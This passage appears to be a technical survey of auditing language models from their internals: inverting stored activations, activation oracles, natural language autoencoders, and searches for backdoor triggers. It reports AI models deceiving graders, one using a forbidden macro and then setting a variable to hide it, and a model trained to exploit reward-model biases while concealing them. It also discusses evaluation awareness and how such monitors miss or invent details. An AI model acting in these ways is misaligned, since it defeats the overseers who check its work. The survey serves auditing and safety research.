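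Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement on C4 to testing more tokens, but the high-accuracy setting also doubled the number of steps. In another experiment, they kept the limit at 2,000 tokens and reached about 84% with 2,000 steps, so both changes probably helped. The highest setting may test a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary at each position, which makes it partly a brute-force search.

SIPIT recovered all of the same 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token, while the high-accuracy setting recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. In this test, checking real tokens throughout the search was faster and more accurate.

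The most frequent errors in the baseline setting involved common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of such tokens lie close together, so a small search error leads to the wrong neighbour, whereas names, numbers and technical terms have more distinctive embeddings. That is plausible, but common tokens also have more chances to fail because they appear more often, and the counts don't correct for this. The 542 wrong tokens came from about 150 failed prompts, so many of them may result from an earlier mistake in the same prompt, which corrupts every later position.

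An auditor can check a recovery without knowing the original text by feeding the recovered tokens back through the model and comparing the resulting activations with the stored ones. The total error stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correct recoveries. For incorrect ones, it jumped at the first wrong token, which shows where the recovery failed, and was about ten orders of magnitude higher by the end.

### Rounded and partial activations

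Rounding can erase the differences that the theorem guarantees. In the toy model with w = 0.52, the prompts (2, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 2) have final activations of 3.1008 and 3.0608, which both round to 3.1 at one decimal place. The rounded activations at all three positions still identify each prompt, because the candidates at each position are 1 apart.

The proof that a prompt's last activation is unique relies on numbers with unlimited digits, which no log stores. With limited precision, the last activation can't always be unique. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, which take up 131,072 bits at 32 bits each. Specifying one token takes about 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 7,800 tokens than possible activations, and some prompts must share one. The model accepts prompts many times longer than this. Nearly all these prompts are gibberish, though, so two ordinary texts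 may never share an activation.

Compressing a model's weights is different from compressing its activations, because rounding the weights produces a slightly different model that can still compute activations at higher precision. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after compressing weights to 8 or 4 bits. They write that compression more than doubled the smallest distance between activations, but at 4 bits that distance less than doubled, rising from 1.274 to 2.281 in Llama and from 1.136 to 1.748 in Mistral.

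A log that stores rounded activations loses information more directly. Von Strauss found no collisions when he rounded activations to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. An operator who may need exact recovery should therefore test the storage format on long, similar prompts.

Monitors often store only the last token's activation, which rules out SIPIT. Nikolaou and colleagues say that exact recovery from this activation is possible in principle, but leave an efficient algorithm to future work. *Rep2Text* (2025) studies how much of the text a trained decoder can recover from the last token's activation.

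### Checking a claimed prompt

An auditor can check whether a particular prompt produced a logged activation by running the same model on that prompt and comparing the activations. This takes one forward pass and no inversion, and comparing the last token's activation is enough. The check could reveal that an operator had left a sentence or a hidden system prompt out of the prompt it handed over.

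The auditor needs the same weights, tokenizer and numerical format. Even then, the activations may not match exactly, because different processors can round differently. To set a reasonable threshold, the auditor could run the prompt several times to measure this noise, then change single tokens to measure how far the activation moves. If the two ranges overlap, the check can't detect a small edit.

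A match shows that the claimed prompt produces the logged activation, but not that a user sent it. Anyone who can alter the log could run the model on a false prompt and store the result. A mismatch doesn't prove that the prompt is false either, since the operator may have updated the model or steered its activations. With the activations at every position, the auditor can find the first one that doesn't match and test whether any other token would produce it. If none does, a changed prompt alone can't explain the mismatch.

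### Information that the model does not use

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity gives "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses" because failed probes can't be due to missing information. They are right that the information is present, if we ignore rounding, but it may not affect anything the model does.

Suppose the small network had a third hidden unit equal to 0.000001·x1, and the output did not depend on it. The activation (0, 1) would become (0, 1, 0.000001) for the input (1, 2) and (0, 1, 0) for (0, 3), so it would now identify the input. The gradient of y with respect to the new unit would be zero, and ablating the unit would not change the output. A successful inversion would recover x1 perfectly but would not show that the output does not depend on the new unit.

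The theorem supports the same conclusion because it holds at initialisation. Even a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing, has a different activation for every prompt. Recovering "the transfer is fraudulent" from a model's activations therefore proves that those words were in the prompt, but not that the model recognised fraud or took it into account. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) treats it as an open question how the recoverable information relates to the directions that matter for prediction.

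### Stored activations as stored text

For privacy, it doesn't matter whether the model used the information. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that activations computed from a user's prompt should have the same legal protection as the prompt. They contrast this with a 2024 paper in which Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's weights are not personal data. The commissioner's argument concerns the model's training text, not activations computed from a new prompt.

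Outsiders may still be unable to recover the text in practice, because SIPIT needs the model's weights and the activations at every position. Someone who steals a log from a company that keeps its model secret may have the log but not the weights. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that they don't define a full threat model, though they name leaked caches and shared computing services as possible sources of activations.

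The operator, however, has both the weights and the log, as does anyone who gets a log from a model with public weights. Even a single activation may reveal the meaning of a prompt. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) trained a decoder to do this, using 2.68 million prompts and their activations from LLaMA 3.2 1B, and intended it for activations estimated from electromagnetic measurements of a device.

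Adding noise to stored activations might protect them, but SIPIT's error bound guarantees recovery unless the noise exceeds half the distance between candidate tokens, and that much noise could also make the log less useful for monitoring. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest this defence but don't test it, and they recommend treating final-layer activations as being as sensitive as the original text. If an operator deletes a user's conversation but keeps the activations at every position, the text may still be recoverable.

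## Describing an activation in words

An operator who kept the full log gains nothing by recovering the prompt. But the log doesn't show how the model interpreted the prompt, for example whether it took a message for a joke or expected a tool to return a wrong result. Exact inversion can't show this either, because an activation can carry details that the model never uses. An auditor can instead find other inputs that produce nearly the same activation and see what they have in common, or train a language model to summarise the activation in sentences.

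Sentences can also express relations, which the Jacobian lens's lists of words can't. But a language model writes fluent sentences whether or not the activation supports them, so an auditor needs a way to check them.

### Inputs that produce nearly the same activation

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, define the information in an activation by the set of inputs that come close to reproducing it. Suppose "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" produce nearly the same activation at some point in a model, while sentences about other people don't. The activation then encodes that the subject is John, and little about leave or dogs. If z is the activation under study and f(x) is the activation that an input x produces at the same point, the set is

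B = { x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

where D is a measure of distance and ε is a threshold. With ε = 0, the set would usually contain only the original input. A larger ε ignores small differences, on the assumption that later layers can't easily make use of them.

Huang and colleagues train a decoder to generate inputs from an activation z, because there are usually too many possible inputs to list. They add noise to z and sample at a high temperature to get varied inputs. They then run each input through the original model and discard it if its activation is more than ε from z, so every input they keep produces a similar activation. The decoder could still miss a whole class of inputs, which would make the activation look more specific than it is. To test for this, they listed all the inputs in one task and elsewhere tried inputs designed to contradict their interpretation.

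In one experiment, a two-layer transformer had to count how often a given letter appeared in a string. For a string with three g's, the activation before the first feed-forward block was close only to those of strings where g was the letter to count, but strings with four g's came about as close as strings with three. After the block, only strings with three g's were close. At a later position in the next layer, counting three c's or three m's gave nearly the same activation as counting three g's, so the model had largely discarded the letter by then.

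Huang and colleagues also used the method to explain the mistakes of a small transformer that added three-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. In a sum such as 248 + 352, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on a carry from the ones. The sets of similar inputs showed that the model did not reliably pass this carry to the position where it predicted the first digit. They found that this failure accounted for all of the model's errors.

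The researchers' interpretations of a known mechanism in GPT-2 Small disagreed with earlier hand-designed experiments on only 3 of 26 attention heads. But the largest model they tried had 1.5 billion parameters, and a person still has to work out what the samples have in common. The researchers also chose a value of ε that let them read off coherent concepts, which gives an auditor some freedom to find the concept they expect.

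### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model under study. The auditor writes a prompt with a question and one placeholder token for each activation. At each placeholder, the oracle's residual stream h changes to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

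where v is the activation from the model under study. The formula scales v to the length of h before adding it, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without further adjustment.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a hidden system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the largest group, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations it received, a task that requires no human labels. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one H100 processor.

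They then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models with secrets, although the oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models. In Taboo, a game where each model gives clues to a secret word but never states it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions encoded in the prompt, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%, but an attack that used only prompting scored higher than both.

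In another test, the oracle received the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, and the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The prompts were harmless, but the answers often reflected the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. An auditing agent that used these answers scored 2 out of 5 on average, which is the score for identifying that subject. A specialised method for comparing models scored the same, but it needed tuning for each task.

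Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and will answer even with little evidence, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles at Anthropic and found that rewording a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. In one example, they replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second version suggests an answer that the oracle can adopt without reading the activation. Their training recipe was minimal, so better oracles may be less sensitive to wording. An auditor should still ask each question in several ways, including some that suggest the opposite answer, and ask the same questions about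 unrelated activations to see how often the oracle gives the suspicious answer anyway.

### The describer's own knowledge

An oracle can answer correctly without revealing anything about the model under study. If the activation encodes "The United States", the oracle can recover those words and, when asked about the currency, supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) tests how far this explains earlier successes. In the paper, "privileged" information is available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

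One study tested two methods: Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the direct predecessor of activation oracles, and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model without any special training. The questions were like those used in earlier work, such as which currency a country uses. The baseline was the same language model, given the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline answered 64% correctly, LIT 64% and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 68%, 61% and 27%. In another test, answering from text reconstructed from the activations matched LIT on most of the tasks. High scores on these questions are therefore not evidence that a method reads anything beyond the input.

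Li and colleagues then taught a model facts about invented people, such as their country and favourite food, and gave it prompts containing a person's name but not the facts. When the facts fitted the stereotypes the names suggested, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts between people, this fell to 3%. With invented names and invented facts, LIT got nothing right in any category.

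They also reversed the experiment by training the describer, but not the model under study, on the facts. A faithful describer would have had nothing to report, but LIT still gave the invented answer for 12% to 45% of questions, depending on the category. Some of these answers probably matched by chance, since each category had ten or fewer possible answers, but even those came from the describer's training.

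These experiments did not include activation oracles, which use more varied training data. Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the test with shuffled facts, using oracles that had never learned those facts. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training data. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. Some information must therefore have come from the activations, though most answers were wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also notes that text recovery makes oracles hard to evaluate, and proposes, among other changes, supplying activations from several layers and training on text that the model itself wrote.

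An auditor can run the same baseline on a real case by giving an ordinary language model the transcript and asking it the same question. If the model gives the same answer as the oracle, the activation has added little.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle answers only the questions it gets, and at the start of an audit nobody may know what to ask. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, needs neither questions nor labelled answers. It consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction, training minimises the average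 squared distance

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

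An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense when it receives an activation, so the researchers first have Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and write down what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. They train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The two are then trained together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because a gradient can't pass back through the choice of words, and it receives higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

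The loss does not require the description to be readable or true. The two models could develop a code that only they can decode, and some early runs without the initial summaries degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. To look for such a code in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a test set-up in which the verbaliser did use wording that only its own reconstructor could decode. The paper exposed this by substituting an independent evaluator.

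NLAs take a lot of computation. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, not counting the initial stage. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor with a long agent log therefore has to choose which tokens to describe.

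### Audits of Claude models

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to study early versions of the model that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In transcripts that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions also referred to the language of the reply in advance, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

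The descriptions suggested that the model was looking for signs of the user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data. This is probably the strongest of the case studies, because the description led to a specific prediction about something outside the model, which anyone with the data could check. Removing those examples and retraining would directly test whether they caused the behaviour.

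In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and that it outweighed a feature for 92 from the tool's result.

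The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The attribution graph confirms where the number came from, but in this case there is no independent check on the description of the model's intent, which matters more to an auditor.

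The same problem affects a case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model used a macro where its instructions forbade macros, then set a variable to indicate that it had used none. The descriptions mentioned a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead it. The paper says that the descriptions "suggest" such reasoning, while *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, says that they "revealed" it. The transcript alone shows that the model made a false statement, so the descriptions add only a possible motive.

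Researchers can test some descriptions by editing them. They change a few words, pass both versions through the reconstructor, and steer the model with the difference between the two vectors. In one experiment, a system prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions produced a vector that increased odd answers more than a random vector did. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so it can't have worked just by making the edited words more likely. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

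### Measured evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without mentioning it. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and had a language model judge whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if the model judged that any of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand, and the model's judgments matched theirs 97% of the time.

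This measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output never mentioned being tested. It also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from real use of Claude Code, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as the approximate noise level. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, so evaluations only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

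Because one flagged description is enough to count a transcript as aware, the measure is also very sensitive to mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). An operator who copies the method should first find out how often it flags ordinary conversations.

No one can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. On six evaluations, steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it. This may be partly because the verbaliser was describing the vector they had added. To avoid this problem, the researchers also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into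 a message from someone in a laboratory. The measure stayed the same or fell on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The measure can also miss awareness that the model states outright. On the blackmail evaluation, the model's text mentioned a test more often than the NLA measure detected one. A sample of fifty random tokens can easily miss the relevant passage, and even descriptions of tokens next to it didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

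If an auditor asks the model whether a transcript looks like a test, the model might reach that conclusion only when asked, and a deceptive model might lie. A verbaliser receives only one activation, so it has less opportunity to make new inferences, though this advantage is still a conjecture.

### The auditing game

The most systematic test of NLAs in an audit used a model organism that Marks and colleagues built from Claude Haiku 3.5. During training, a second model, called a reward model, often scores a language model's answers. The researchers trained Haiku on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models. For example, the documents said that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

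Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 various sets of tools. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the audited model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just find the odd behaviours.

| Access to training data | Agents with an NLA | Agents with an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Could find the root cause | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Won more often than without the NLA | No reliable gain |
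| Only the first-stage documents | No gain, because searching the documents already worked well | No reliable gain |

In earlier work, auditors had succeeded only when they could search the training data or train an SAE on it. In a typical success without the training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read NLA descriptions that called this a known reward-model bias. The NLA helped agents find what connected the odd behaviours, but did not help them find more of those behaviours.

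Agents with all the data did worse than agents with only the first-stage documents. Those with all the data assumed the misbehaviour came from the later training and mostly searched there, but the invented study was in the first-stage documents.

Li and colleagues' objection applies here because the verbaliser began as a copy of the model organism, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. Given an activation about chocolate in a recipe, it might have recalled the study from its own weights even if the activation contained no trace of it. This hardly matters for finding out what someone taught the model, because the copy learned the same things, but it does matter for the claim that the model was knowingly exploiting the biases when it wrote the recipe. NLAs trained on a later layer named individual biases but didn't mention reward models. This counts against pure recall, because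 a verbaliser that relied only on memory should mention reward models at either layer.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the problem by using verbalisers trained on the original models to describe fine-tuned copies. Each of the twelve copies hinted at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalisers couldn't have learned the secret in training, but they might have inferred a word like "moon" from hints in the text.

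The scoring may have favoured NLAs slightly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier rubric to credit evidence from the model's internals, though they finalised it before applying it to all runs. The game also involved only one model organism. *AuditBench* has 56, and tools that used internals did relatively poorly on it.

### False details in descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model is reading. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many claims from these descriptions and found that statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. They therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and discount isolated details.

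This works for claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Claims about a model's intentions can't be checked this way, and the researchers didn't measure how often those claims are false. A claim such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader" may also be more like a specific detail than a theme.

Training for accurate reconstruction does not reliably remove false claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims hurts the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to judge a single claim. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that, to reconstruct an activation, a description only has to distinguish it from other activations. A description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty can still lead the reconstructor to nearly the right vector. In the paper's experiment, the true description won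 all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent versions that contained one, two or four false claims, where chance would be 50%.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* examined a publicly released NLA with a reconstruction score of 0.84. It found support in the activation for only about 2% of the specific claims that a language model picked out as important. The test detected a topic known to be present only 28% of the time, but even if it misses specific claims at the same rate, the real figure would be only about 7%. A good reconstruction score evidently depends on getting the gist right and is little evidence that the details are correct.

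### Attempts to reduce invented content

Studies disagree about whether NLAs make more false claims as training continues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their Claude NLAs made false claims at a roughly constant rate. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased under the standard method, even as descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that scores on all their tests improved early in training, but that some auditing abilities could later decline. An auditor who trains an NLA should therefore decide when to stop training based on its performance on known cases, not its reconstruction score.

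*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* proposes a different reward. The standard loss compares the activation with a single best guess. Suppose one description fits activations of exactly −1 or 1, while another fits values spread smoothly around 0 with the same variance. The best guess is 0 for both, with the same average squared error, so the loss scores them equally even though only the first description rules out 0. The paper's method, Flow-NLA, models the distribution of activations that fit a description and rewards the verbaliser when the real activation is likely under that distribution. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of invented details.

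*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) separates reading the activation from answering questions. Its method, AVPO, first reconstructs the source text from the activation of the last token, without being given a question. A second language model then answers questions using only the reconstructed text, which the auditor can inspect. To improve the reconstructions, the researchers generate eight for each activation, score them, and train the model to make higher-scoring ones more likely relative to lower-scoring ones. The score is weighted 35% on the gist, 35% on details and 30% on matching names and numbers.

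On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, AVPO beat the strongest competing method by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about gist and 9.3 points on questions about details. Another test used harmful requests and one-sentence clinical summaries, neither of which was in the training data. In the table, UAV is another method trained to answer questions, and the last row shows the results without any information about the text.

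| Method | Intent of harmful request correct | Patient's name invented | Name correct | Age correct within 2 years | Sex correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 54% | 99% | 1% | 33% | 99% |
| LatentQA (LIT) | 57% | 90% | 9% | 39% | 100% |
| UAV | 66% | 87% | 8% | 32% | 100% |
| AVPO before preference training | 64% | 6% | 0% | 49% | 96% |
| AVPO after four rounds | 77% | 10% | 3% | 27% | 70% |
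| No information | 7% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

AVPO invented far fewer names, but mostly because it left names out, and it recovered the correct name in only 3% of cases. The reduction came from the two-stage design, since the version before preference training invented even fewer names. Preference training made the method better at identifying intent but worse at identifying age and sex, and on sex it did no better than guessing. Preference training also raised the share of outputs that were at least half repeated phrases from 0.6% to 28.4% on the main test set.

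Zhao and colleagues did not compare AVPO with NLAs, and their training texts were no longer than 64 tokens. AVPO also has a narrower purpose, because its score rewards agreement with the source text. Anything the model had added, such as a suspicion that a request was a test, would count as an error. AVPO could help an auditor who has a stored activation but no prompt, because an invented name in the description might implicate the wrong person. An auditor who has the prompt and wants to know what the model inferred from it would still need an oracle or an NLA.

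## Searching for an input that would produce a given output

An auditor may have an alarming reply but neither the prompt nor any stored activations, or may suspect a backdoor that nobody has yet seen triggered. The auditor then has no activation to invert, but can use the same kind of gradient search to adjust a guessed input until the model's output matches the target. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

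Suppose the auditor of the small network knows only that y was 4. At the guess (1, 0), y is 3 and the input gradient is (3, −3). Raising x1 and lowering x2 by one-sixth each brings y to 4, so the search ends at about (1.17, −0.17). The inputs (2, 1) and (2, 4) also produce 4, so the auditor can't tell from the search which input the network received.

### A continuous search over words

A pixel's brightness can change by any small amount, so a gradient step on an image gives another image. Text is made of discrete tokens, however, and no token lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". A gradient step on a token's embedding usually ends at a vector that belongs to no token, and the nearest real token may be too far away for the gradient to predict how substituting it would change the output.

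Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, get around this with an algorithm called SODA. For each position in the unknown input, SODA keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The model then receives the weighted average of all the token embeddings. With three tokens and scores of 0.1, 0 and 0, SODA's usual settings give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The scores can change smoothly, so gradients can guide them. SODA repeats four steps:

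1. Run the model on the blended embeddings and compare its output with the target.
2. Backpropagate the difference to the scores and update them with a modified version of Adam.
3. Shrink all the scores slightly towards zero.
4. Take the highest-scoring token at each position, run the model on that real text, and stop if the output matches.

SODA also clears Adam's running averages at regular intervals and, if it still has no match, restarts from random scores. Without these additions, blending tokens recovered 23.4% of inputs, slightly fewer than the 24.6% recovered by a plain search over embeddings. The full method recovered 79.5%, and leaving out only the shrinking step cut this to 20.0%.

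These figures are for TinyStories-33M, a very small model, and random sequences of one to ten tokens. SODA received all the logits for one output token. The table shows how often it recovered the whole sequence for this model and larger ones, using 1,000 sequences of each length.

| Model | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33M parameters | 50,257 | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
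| GPT-2 Small, 85M | 50,257 | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 50,257 | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B | 151,936 | 93.2% | 67.4% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3B | 151,936 | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0% |

Skapars and colleagues conclude that input length and vocabulary size affect how hard a model is to invert more than the number of parameters does. The GPT-2 results support this, because the larger model is about 18 times the size of the smaller and was no harder to invert. The Qwen results support it less well, because the larger model was clearly harder to invert when inputs had four or more tokens. The evidence about vocabulary size comes from comparing model families that also differ in their training.

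Ordinary text is easier to recover than random tokens. On the TinyStories model, SODA recovered 95.7% of excerpts from children's stories like those in the model's training data, and 87.6% of excerpts from Reddit comments. With 100 restarts, it recovered some passages of up to 17 tokens. But on 5,000 synthetic user messages of 15 to 24 tokens, it recovered none in full. Most real prompts are even longer, so SODA cannot yet be used to reconstruct a lost conversation.

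### Incomplete logs and false matches

Few logs contain every logit. In another experiment, Skapars and colleagues used inputs of at most three tokens and varied how much of the output SODA could use. The last column shows the share of SODA's apparent successes in which the input it found reproduced the available output but was not the original.

| Available output | Originals recovered | False matches |
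|---|---|---|
| Text, 1 token | 0.7% | 98.2% |
| Text, 10 tokens | 9.1% | 48.8% |
| Text, 25 tokens | 14.8% | 15.0% |
| Text, 100 tokens | 16.7% | 0% |
| 25 tokens with the top 5 logits for each | 85.7% | 0% |
| 1 token with all 50,257 logits | 99.9% | 0% |

A short reply such as "Yes" fits a huge number of prompts, so an input that reproduces it is almost no evidence about what the user wrote. Longer replies rule out more candidates, but the zero for 100 tokens may not hold for longer inputs, because there are far more of them to rule out. The text-only search also assumes that the model always chose its most likely token, but deployed models often don't. An operator who wants to investigate incidents later could store a few logits with each token, though this would also make it easier for anyone who obtained both the log and the weights to recover users' prompts.

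A failed search is also ambiguous, because the input may not exist, it may have a different length from the one the auditor specified, or the search may have missed it. Skapars and colleagues consider a case where someone falsely claims that a company's model produced a harmful text. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, so they argue that a failure gives 90% confidence that no four-token input produced the text. But 90% is the chance that the search finds an input if one exists, which differs from the chance that none exists if the search fails. If the auditor was already 90% sure that such an input existed, a failed search lowers this only to 47%.

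### Reconstructing a backdoor's trigger

An auditor who suspects a backdoor may have no example of the bad output. Auditors in this position usually look for a single small change that makes the model give the same output for many different inputs. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to image classifiers. One of its examples is a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a particular symbol is in the picture.

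For each label, the search uses gradients to adjust a patch and a mask that sets which pixels the patch replaces. It minimises the classification error for that label, averaged over many images, plus a penalty for the size of the mask. Making a network identify every face as the same person should normally require changing much of each picture. If the network has a backdoor, a smaller change is enough, so the smallest patch for the backdoor's label should be unusually small.

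Suppose the median patch size over all labels is 100 pixels, and the median distance from that median is 10. Multiplying 10 by 1.4826 gives 14.8, which would be the standard deviation if the sizes followed a bell curve. A label with a 12-pixel patch scores (100 − 12)/14.8, or about 5.9. The usual cutoff is 2, so this label is a strong suspect. Medians work better than averages here because one extreme patch barely affects them.

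A score just above 2 means much less. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, so a clean classifier with 100 labels would have about two labels past the cutoff. A small patch also does not prove sabotage. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* points out that backdoors also occur naturally in models that nobody poisoned.

### Finding a trigger in noisy gradients

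A search for the smallest patch suits a small trigger, but a trigger can also be a faint overlay on the whole image. *Poison as a Cure* (Chan and Ong, 2019) studied both kinds, using single-pixel triggers and a second picture overlaid at 20% opacity. Chan and Ong expected the input gradient of a poisoned image to be large wherever the trigger was, because the neurons that respond to a trigger need large weights to override the rest of the image. But the gradients of individual images were too noisy to show this pattern.

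Their solution was to combine many gradients. They took all the training images labelled with the attacker's target class, both clean and poisoned, and subtracted the average gradient. They then found the first principal vector, the direction in which the gradients vary most. In their model, a poisoned image's gradient is a shared signal μ plus random noise, and a clean image's gradient is noise alone. If the noise has variance η in every direction and a fraction ε of the images are poisoned, the average squared size of the gradients along μ is

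ε‖μ‖² + η

and in every other direction it is η. With ε = 0.1, ‖μ‖ = 3 and η = 1, this is 1.9 along the signal and 1 elsewhere, so the signal stands out even though nine-tenths of the images lack it.

The resulting vector looked like the trigger, but not when Chan and Ong used only clean images. They also measured how clearly each class's gradients split into two clusters along its principal vector. The attacker's target class split most clearly in all 18 experiments. However, the method needs the poisoned training images, which an auditor with only the finished model won't have.

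### Searching for the target instead of the trigger

A language model that writes free text has no short list of labels to test. Shen, Cheng and colleagues note in *BAIT* (2025) that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Gradient searches for triggers in these models also tend to oscillate instead of settling on an answer, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026).

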